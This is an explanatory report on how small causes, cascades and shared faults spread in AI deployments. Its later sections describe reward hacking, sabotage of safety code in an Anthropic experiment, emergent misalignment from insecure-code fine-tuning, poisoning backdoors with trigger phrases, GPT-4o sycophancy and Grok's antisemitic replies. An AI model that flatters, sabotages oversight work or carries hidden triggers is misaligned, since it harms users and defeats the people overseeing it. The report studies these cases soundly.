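# Butterfly effects and unforeseen consequences in large interconnected AI deployments

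## The butterfly effect, cascades and common-cause failures

The butterfly effect, a term from meteorology, is the popular name for sensitive dependence, in which two nearly identical starting states of a system grow far apart. In ordinary speech, the term also covers any small cause with a large consequence, such as a tree branch that sets off a regional blackout or a bad file that stops thousands of computers. The blackout is a cascade, because each failure causes further ones. The computers fail together because they share a faulty part, and engineers call this a common-cause failure. All three mechanisms matter for AI, because a very large number of organisations now use a small number of models, and these models increasingly pass work to one another. The mechanisms need different remedies, and the differences are easiest to see in older, simpler systems.

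### Lorenz's rounded number

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, was running a twelve-variable weather model on an early desk-sized computer. To look more closely at one stretch of simulated weather, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. About an hour later, the machine had simulated two months of weather, and the new figures looked nothing like the old ones.

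He suspected a weak vacuum tube. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at Fifty*, reprint his account of what he found instead. The new values at first repeated the old ones, then differed by a unit in the last decimal place, and from there the difference doubled every four days or so until all resemblance disappeared in the second month. To save space the printout gave only three decimals, while the machine calculated with more. The journalist Olivia Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, gives one of the values: .506127, which Lorenz entered as .506. The arithmetic fits his recollection. A gap of 0.000127 needs about thirteen doublings to reach the size of the variables themselves, and at four days each that comes to 52 days. (The date fits less well. Lorenz had already mentioned the rounding effect at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960, according to Motter and Campbell.)

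Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the butterfly effect to three equations that involve no chance, and gave a general argument for it. A system that stays within bounds must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, the system would then keep following its earlier path and so repeat itself. Small differences therefore cannot stay small in a bounded system that never settles into a repeating cycle. As a result, any error in observing the present, however small, may make an acceptable forecast of the distant future impossible.

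Lorenz's talk with the butterfly in its title came nine years later. According to Shukla (2026), in *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*, Philip Merilees, who convened the conference session, supplied the title about Brazil and Texas while Lorenz was out of the country; Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull. The talk is much more careful than its title. Lorenz (1972) pointed out in *Predictability* that if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap and everything people do, and that a flap that can cause a tornado "can equally well be instrumental in preventing a tornado". He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances don't change the number of tornadoes and at most change the order in which they occur.

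He did not answer the title question, and he doubted, among other things, whether a disturbance could cross the equator. Atmospheric scientists still disagree about the answer. Roger Pielke Sr told Campbell that the literal answer is a categorical no, while Bo-Wen Shen regards the butterfly as a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved.

### How fast a difference grows

For two runs that start close together, the usual growth law is

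d(t) = d(0)·exp(λt),

where d(0) is the gap at the start, d(t) is the gap at time t, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference between two runs grows. A positive λ means exponential growth. With a negative λ the difference dies away. Lorenz's doubling every four days corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 per day. The law holds only while the gap is small, because two runs cannot move further apart than the range within which the system moves.

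The logistic map illustrates all of this. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). If x is written as sin²θ, the new value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step simply doubles the angle. Any error in the angle also doubles, so λ for this map is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

If two runs start 10^-10 apart, the gap between them is on average about 10^-7 after ten steps, 10^-4 after twenty and 0.1 after thirty. After about 33 steps it is as wide as the whole interval, and neither run can be used to predict the other. For most of that time, an observer checking three decimal places would have seen no difference.

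Measuring the starting point more accurately extends a forecast only slightly. The time until a forecast fails is (1/λ)·ln(Δ/d(0)), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, d(0) is the initial error and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Each further decimal digit of accuracy therefore adds the same small amount of time. For the logistic map it adds 3.3 steps, so a measurement a million times more accurate adds about twenty. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) proves that using this map's exact solution doesn't extend the forecast either. The formula for the nth value contains the factor 2^n, which multiplies any rounding error in the starting angle, so the forecast fails after as many steps as it would with step-by-step calculation.

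### Why divergence is not yet harm

The two runs of the logistic map have diverged after 33 steps, but in the long run they still visit the same values with the same frequency. If one state in a thousand were dangerous, each run would reach it about once in a thousand steps, and the original disturbance would affect only when that happened. Lorenz made the same point about tornadoes. Most diverging paths are equally good. For example, a commuter who leaves home a minute late meets entirely different cars but still gets to work.

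This reassurance applies only to long-run averages. The order of events still matters a great deal in systems that run only once or can do something irreversible. The reassurance also covers disturbances to a system's state but not changes to its rule. If the 4 in the logistic map is replaced with 3.2, the long-run frequencies change, and almost every run ends up alternating between roughly 0.51 and 0.80. A typing error in one request to an AI model changes a starting state, whereas an update to the model changes the rule for every request that follows. Showing that such errors are harmless on average therefore does not show that updates are.

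The altered map also shows damping. Once a run is near its two-value cycle, a small difference shrinks to about a sixth of its size every two steps, so a nudge that would have grown to dominate a run of the original map dies out in this one. Shukla gives a more physical example, comparing an oscillator and a pendulum under the same periodic driving. He displaced each by a thousandth of a unit. In the oscillator, the gap never exceeded 0.0024. In the pendulum, it grew until the displaced copy had gone over the top while the original was still swinging back and forth. The nudge was identical in both, so its size can hardly explain the different outcomes. Cook, a mathematician writing on his own website, suggests that sensitive systems are sensitive only in particular ways and may otherwise withstand quite large shocks. He offers no data, but records of power failures also suggest this.

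### Cascades

A cascade needs something to break, or at least to go wrong, and then to cause further trouble. The quantity that matters is the reproduction number R, the average number of further failures or errors that one causes directly. One initial failure causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and so on. For R below 1 the total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R).

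The mean cascade contains two failures at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a failure to the mean, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. An operator who has seen only short cascades may therefore have little warning that a modest change in the system has made long ones likely. Cascade sizes also vary widely around the mean, with many cascades stopping at once and a few running very long.

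The formula comes from epidemiology, where *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* applies it to diseases that spread poorly between people. Chains of infection always die out when R is below 1, and can still die out by chance when it is above 1. In the paper's model, a chain that starts from a single case with R above 1 dies out with probability 1/R, so a pathogen with R = 2 dies out half the time. The same calculation applies to errors that pass between AI agents, though measuring R there is a separate problem.

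Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) measured R for power lines in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, using 14 years of records from a large North American utility, with 10,942 automatic line outages. They treated a cascade as over after an hour without outages, and within a cascade they treated a gap of more than a minute as the start of a new generation of outages. R was 0.28, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% never spread beyond the initial outages. Someone studying only famous blackouts would leave these out, which makes a grid look far more fragile than it is.

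An R measured inside one network can understate the risk of a cascade when networks depend on each other. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes an average of 0.5 further failures there and 0.6 in the communications network that controls it, and the same holds in reverse. Each network looks safe by itself, with an R of 0.5, but each failure causes 1.1 others across the two networks, so a cascade may keep growing until no components are left to fail. When the networks are unequal, one number is no longer enough. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) replaces R with a table of how many failures a failure in each network causes, on average, in that network and in the others. The table's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which total failures grow per generation, then serves as R.

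### Common-cause failures

Dobson and colleagues found an R of 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the rest. Storms may make one failure more likely to cause another, but they also knock out lines independently, and several such outages within an hour look exactly like propagation in the records. Dobson and colleagues raise this difficulty and do not claim to have resolved it. The distinction affects the remedy, because cutting the links between lines would stop a true cascade but would not prevent outages that the storm causes directly.

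Common-cause failures do the most damage where engineers rely on spares. If a pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, two pumps that fail independently will both fail once in a million attempts. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that the pumps share, such as a bad batch of parts or the same maintenance mistake, both will fail about once in a hundred thousand attempts, ten times as often as if their failures were independent. A third pump of the same make may not help much.

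That one-in-a-hundred figure is realistic. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07% for a class of motor-driven pumps in American nuclear plants, rising to about 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause. The recorded number of common-cause events in these plants has fallen steeply, from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. This decline is partly a problem for Ma and colleagues, because it leaves them short of data for their estimates.

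### Are some accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties, however hard people work at safety. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other outside the intended sequence of operation, whether or not anyone designed them to. The other is tight coupling, in which links are so fast or rigid that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Hidden Cove's *when accidents are normal* quotes his definition of tight coupling, that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". When a system has both properties, minor failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds parts and interactions. Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests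 of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown.

"Normal" here means built into the system, but such accidents may be rare. A *Book Review* on Ohio University's website quotes Perrow's explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley replied with research on what they called high-reliability organisations. From the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which were all complex and tightly coupled but had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's account would suggest. They attributed this record to constant training, close attention to small faults, overlapping checks, and shifting authority to whoever was nearest the problem, so that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could halt operations.

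The two sides may not contradict each other. Perrow gave no rate, so a decade without an accident on an aircraft carrier does not refute him, and it is hard to see what would. In his 1999 edition, he treated the Y2K computer problem as the quintessential normal accident. After an enormous repair effort, the date change caused only scattered minor faults, and either side can claim that result. The Berkeley studies have a different weakness, because the researchers chose organisations that were already doing well. Still, the nuclear figures are awkward for the stronger reading of Perrow, since Three Mile Island was his leading example and the same industry later recorded a tenfold fall in one important class of failure. Even if accidents are inevitable in the very long run, people seem able to influence how often they happen a good deal.

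Much of that influence depends on having time to act. Dobson and colleagues chose their one-hour and one-minute gaps because grid operators usually finish their responses within an hour, while automatic protection acts within a minute. The sailor on the flight deck can stop a launch because there is time to see that something is wrong. When a failure passes along a link in less than a second, nobody can react in time, so skill and vigilance can affect the outcome only beforehand, when people design the system and test changes to it.

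## How a rounding error or a rewording changes one model's output

A language model writes by repeating one calculation, much as the logistic map does. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Most services pick partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but rounding often changes the answer, as it did in Lorenz's case.

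### From a rounded sum to a different text

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits and round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives a sum that also rounds down to 1.

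Rounding errors would be the same on every run if the numbers were always added in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the changes in order to batching. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The paper rejects the common explanation that the many processors on a graphics chip (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get identical results to the last bit.

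The difference usually has no visible effect. It changes the text only when the token margin, the gap between the model's two highest scores for the next token, is very small. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs produced different words. The new word then becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the text may change too.

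Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to the large open model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

### How often a token flips

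If each token has a probability p of flipping, a text of n tokens contains at least one flip with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1% and n at 1,000, this comes to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Measured rates are higher. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared five open models' output at various batch sizes with a fixed reference and found that 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped. Even 0.3% would make at least one flip in 1,000 tokens about 95% likely. However, the formula wrongly assumes that every token is equally likely to flip. None of the 1,000 Feynman answers flipped in the first 102 tokens.

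*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) gives flip rates by token margin for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with its weights compressed to about four bits each. The disturbance came from caching, in which a server reuses intermediate results from earlier requests. Reusing them also changes the order of additions. A margin of 0.1 means the most probable token is about 1.1 times as probable as the second, and a margin of 3 means about 20 times.

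| Token margin | Positions | Flips | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly nine in ten positions had a margin above 3 and never flipped. Across the whole table, the flip rate is 0.7%, in the middle of Chu and colleagues' range.

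The divergence also grows differently from Lorenz's, which doubled every four days. Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate values that a model stores for each token and found that the gap between the two runs stayed level until a token first flipped, then jumped by a factor of between 12 and 82. So the error does not build up steadily the way it did in the clock of the Patriot missile system, and a Lyapunov exponent would describe it badly. When Chu and colleagues restored the reference values at each flip, an average of one to two and a half corrections per answer kept the whole text identical.

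### What happens to the answers

Yuan and colleagues measured the practical effect in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). The largest effects were in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often have very small token margins. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, over 90% of the answers on a mathematics test diverged somewhere. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, 2.2% did. However, FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs.

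On AIME'24, a set of competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a larger test, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 1 point. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a normal temperature and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, which gave a standard deviation between set-ups of less than a point. As with Lorenz's tornadoes, individual answers changed but the long-run average hardly did.

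The caching experiment in *Same Request, Different Answer* extends this to agents, AI models that take actions with tools over many steps. It used 80 tasks and processed one request at a time, which removed any effect of batching. With caching off, every repeated run matched the original, down to the probability of each token. Turning caching on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the number format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 37% with 16-bit weights to 83% with 4-bit weights. The arithmetic for compressed weights produced larger rounding differences, though near-ties were hardly more common after compression.

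A server's earlier work also affected the output. In the default configuration of one popular program, between 20% and 29% of tasks took a different course when the same workload ran twice in a row. Once the researchers restored the contents of the cache, each result repeated exactly. The system was deterministic, but its output depended on the cache, which neither the user nor the request controlled.

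These changes had little effect on whether answers were right. On 500 school mathematics problems, caching changed the text of 45% of answers, but only nine went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents solved too few of their tasks for a similar comparison, so this result covers only single answers, not long chains of actions.

An earlier caching study, *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026), compared 31,500 pairs of runs of three small open models in a 16-bit format, and the cached and uncached texts differed in every pair. In the 32-bit format FP32, no tokens flipped, which is good evidence that rounding is the cause. The 100% figure is much weaker evidence of how often caching changes the output. The models answered only 1% to 7% of the problems correctly, and in a controlled comparison with FP32, the 16-bit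 runs had a flip rate of about 1.1% and a divergence roughly a hundred times smaller than in the main experiment. These smaller numbers are much more consistent with rounding than the main experiment's results are.

### Constant, chaotic and signal-dominated regimes

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined the calculation of a single token. A model first turns its prompt into lists of numbers. The researchers changed those numbers very slightly and measured the effect on the model's internal output just before it scores the possible next tokens. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts from each of two datasets, and GPT-OSS-20B with ten from each.

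The effect depended mainly on the size of the change. In 32-bit arithmetic, changes below roughly 10^-10 usually vanished in the rounding and left the output identical to the last bit, which Islam and colleagues call the constant regime. In the chaotic regime, a change is just large enough to survive the first rounding, and the later layers can amplify it enormously. The result then depends on accidents of rounding, and it makes little difference which way the input moved. With much larger changes, such as 0.1, the direction matters again and the output responds roughly as calculus would predict. This is the signal-dominated regime. Coarser number formats move these thresholds upwards but do not remove them. ("Chaotic" is a looser term here than in Lorenz's work, because a model has a fixed number of layers and the growth cannot continue indefinitely.)

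Islam and colleagues moved the input along a line in tiny steps, and defined the instability of each step as the change in the output divided by the size of the step. The median instability was zero, while the mean ran from about 260,000 to nearly 9 million. The output is flat almost everywhere, with rare small jumps, and dividing those jumps by the tiny step size makes the mean huge. For example, if 999 of 1,000 steps of 10^-12 change nothing and one shifts the output by 0.0001, the instability of that one step is 0.0001/10^-12, or 100 million. The median over all the steps is then zero and the mean is 100,000.

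To find out whether such jumps can change a token, Islam and colleagues altered the input for the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens were almost tied. They then tested a grid of points spaced 10^-10 apart, going no further than 10^-8 from the start in each direction. Between 15% and 16% of neighbouring points gave different tokens, so the choice near a tie is practically a matter of luck. However, they had constructed this tie, and on the ordinary prompts the average token margin was between 0.5 and 1 and barely moved under the tiny changes. They also suggest that rounding explains high failure rates in teams of AI agents. Committees of models can diverge, but these experiments included no agents.

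### Evidence from frontier models

Almost all of these measurements come from open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model tested is Qwen3-235B. Nobody outside the companies can repeat Yuan and colleagues' experiment on a closed frontier model, because customers don't control the GPUs or the batches. They can only resend the same request and compare the results.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran each of 20 questions five times. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0 different action sequences per question, so they practically always repeated the same actions. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. The count covers only actions, so the wording may have varied more. GPT-5's figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting, according to *Wrong and More Confident*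 (2026). Outsiders therefore can't separate rounding noise from deliberate randomness in these models.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions ten times for each imaginary respondent, at the low temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. Frontier models can be very repeatable in short tasks, but no experiment comparable to the hardware experiments shows how repeatable they are over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

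### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Software can avoid the batch effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this batch-invariant computation, all of Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method is slower, however. A smaller model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds normally. Chu and colleagues propose reducing the extra computation by recalculating a token only when its margin is small. Recalculating 15% to 19% of the tokens made whole answers repeatable for two ordinary models, but a reasoning model needed about half of its tokens recalculated.

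The guarantee covers a particular combination of hardware and software. Batch-invariant programs can still give different results on different types of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out.

A repeatable system can still be unstable. The logistic map is chaotic, even though it gives exactly the same results every time it starts from the same number on the same machine. Similarly, a batch-invariant model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is very useful for debugging because engineers can reproduce a failure exactly. But batch invariance does not make the model less sensitive to small changes in what people type, such as an extra space.

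### Rewording and formatting

Rewording a prompt would change a model's scores even if computers never rounded anything, and it has a larger effect than rounding does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares the two effects in the same models at temperature zero. When gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, received identical prompts, 24% of its outputs were distinct, compared with 57% when the prompts varied slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Random sampling had a larger effect than either, with nearly every output from gpt-4o-mini different at a temperature of 0.7.

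Older models could be very sensitive to wording and formatting. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could shift scores on some tasks by up to 76 points. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst wording for Llama-2-70B-chat.

The effect is smaller in more recent models but has not disappeared. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard tests without changing the right answers, and checked samples to make sure. Their figures give the drop in score from the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7, although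 GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile. Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered both models' scores by less than 2 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6.

A single alteration changed the ranking among the study's six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues estimate that wording accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' results and about half in most of the open ones. They ran each test only once, so these shares include some run-to-run noise and are upper limits.

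*AlienBench* (2026), which has the newest measurements, scores models' descriptions of an alien creature for novelty. Across six wordings of the request, the average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude scored higher with four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra with the other two. With only ten responses per wording, some of this variation is chance. Some may also be reasonable, because rewording can slightly change what is being requested, for example by specifying that the being "evolved" on its planet.

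Rounding and rewording differ most in how they affect averages. In the experiments above, rounding noise had no clear direction, so it mostly cancelled out over many answers. Typos and awkward formatting usually lowered accuracy, and repeating the same flawed prompt does not average that loss away. A typo in a user's message affects one conversation, but a typo in the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it, is present in every conversation.

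## How one change to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it

Everyone who uses the same chatbot shares its system prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Companies that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, but they still share the weights. A bad edit to either can therefore harm many people at once, even if no failure causes another. In spring 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At that size, a fault that harms one user in 100,000 harms 5,000 people.

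*The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrara, 2023) applies Lorenz's phrase to faults of this kind. One example is a widely used American healthcare algorithm that measured patients' medical need by the cost of their care. Because use of healthcare differed by race, the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients. This is closer to a common-cause failure than to sensitive dependence, because one poor assumption applied to every patient and pushed the scores in the same direction each time.

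### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and other qualities, and each has a weighting. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes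 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weighting can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.58. At 40%, the candid answer scores 0.62 and the flattering one 0.66. Whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, and every round of training pushes the model towards flattery.

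OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial had a weakness that more users would not have fixed. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the reward in training. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, so the product and its test shared a cause of failure. Even a staged rollout, which widens a release only if nothing breaks, offers little protection against a fault that improves the measured results.

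The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how many people were harmed, and it presents its explanation of the training as an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

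### Grok's old instructions

Ten weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong without any change to its weights. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The update accidentally brought back old instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During the 16 hours those instructions were live, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted.

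The old instructions were a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until particular conditions expose it. xAI experimented with removing lines and traced the behaviour to three of them. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. These instructions are unremarkable in a friendly thread, but in a hateful one, reflecting the tone meant writing hateful replies. Each reply then became part of the thread that Grok read next.

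xAI's head of legal affairs later told members of Congress that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. The letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, adds that other services using the same model were unaffected. If so, the fault reached only the users of one product, though that product posts in public. A similar fault in the weights would have reached every service built on the model.

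Outsiders can't easily check this account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different edit. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blames the older lines in its statement, but the old and new lines may both have contributed. xAI had already promised in May, after Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, that nobody would be able to modify its prompts without review, according to a letter from senators that Senator Hickenlooper's office published. Such a review might have missed the July fault anyway, because an update to other code had switched on existing prompt wording that nobody had edited.

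Later that month, Willison (2025) reported xAI's explanation of a fault in its next model, Grok 4. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet, found "MechaHitler" jokes that the first fault had prompted, and drew on them in its answer. xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of programming help, each containing code with a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned; for example, it recommended harmful acts or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o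 gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

In the most useful comparison, the training examples kept the flawed code, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. Training on the original examples probably strengthened some general tendency to harm the user, because that tendency accounted for them. In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then behaved normally until someone used the phrase, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

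Follow-up work in 2026 suggests that the effect is fairly general. The version of the paper published in *Nature* in January reports that the worst-affected model gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train models to give bad advice in a single field, and succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes elsewhere. Without the penalty, training produced general misbehaviour, which was more stable and fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights.

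These experiments do not show that deployed models behave this way. The researchers deliberately used data that was bad throughout, unlike a company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary business records. The developer's own training is the greater concern because it affects everyone who uses the model, while a customer's fine-tuning changes only that customer's copy. One experiment comes closer to the developer's training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took programming tasks from the company's real training and let a model learn to cheat on them. As the model cheated more, it also misbehaved more in unrelated ways. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Changing about one line of the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable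 reduced the misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the cheating continued. The 12% figure can't be used as an estimate for any released model, because the researchers had first given the model documents describing the cheats and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable.

A developer can also introduce a fault unintentionally by training on text that somebody else wrote. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed a few doctored documents into the training text. About 250 documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest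 model was trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of that text. Within this range, the attack's success depended on the number of doctored documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, contrary to the frequent assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make larger models safer.

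The implanted behaviour was only a nuisance, and the result may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviours may be harder to implant, later safety training may remove them, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The experiment makes a latent fault in a widely shared model more plausible, but it does not show that any deployed model has one.

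### Ten firms and one model

Researchers describe many organisations relying on the same model, supplier or component as a monoculture, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop. Suppose ten firms each use an AI model that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If all ten use the same model and any failure affects every firm at once, the chance is 1%.

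Sharing a model does not by itself change the expected number of failures, which is 0.1 a day across ten deployments either way. With ten independent models, at least one fails on 9.6% of days. A shared model fails on only 1% of days, but each failure affects all ten deployments at once.

Independence is a very strong assumption, though, and buying from ten suppliers helps only to the extent that their models fail for different reasons. If one failure in a hundred has a cause common to all ten models, as with the nuclear industry's pumps, all ten fail together on about one day in 10,000. That is far less often than with a single shared model, but 10^16 times as often as if the models failed independently.

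Simultaneous failures matter most when firms can substitute for one another. If one pharmacy's system fails, patients can go to another, but not if every pharmacy has the same fault. For a service without substitutes, ten failures on one day may be no worse than ten spread over three months, and they may be easier to notice.

### Why firms might choose the same model anyway

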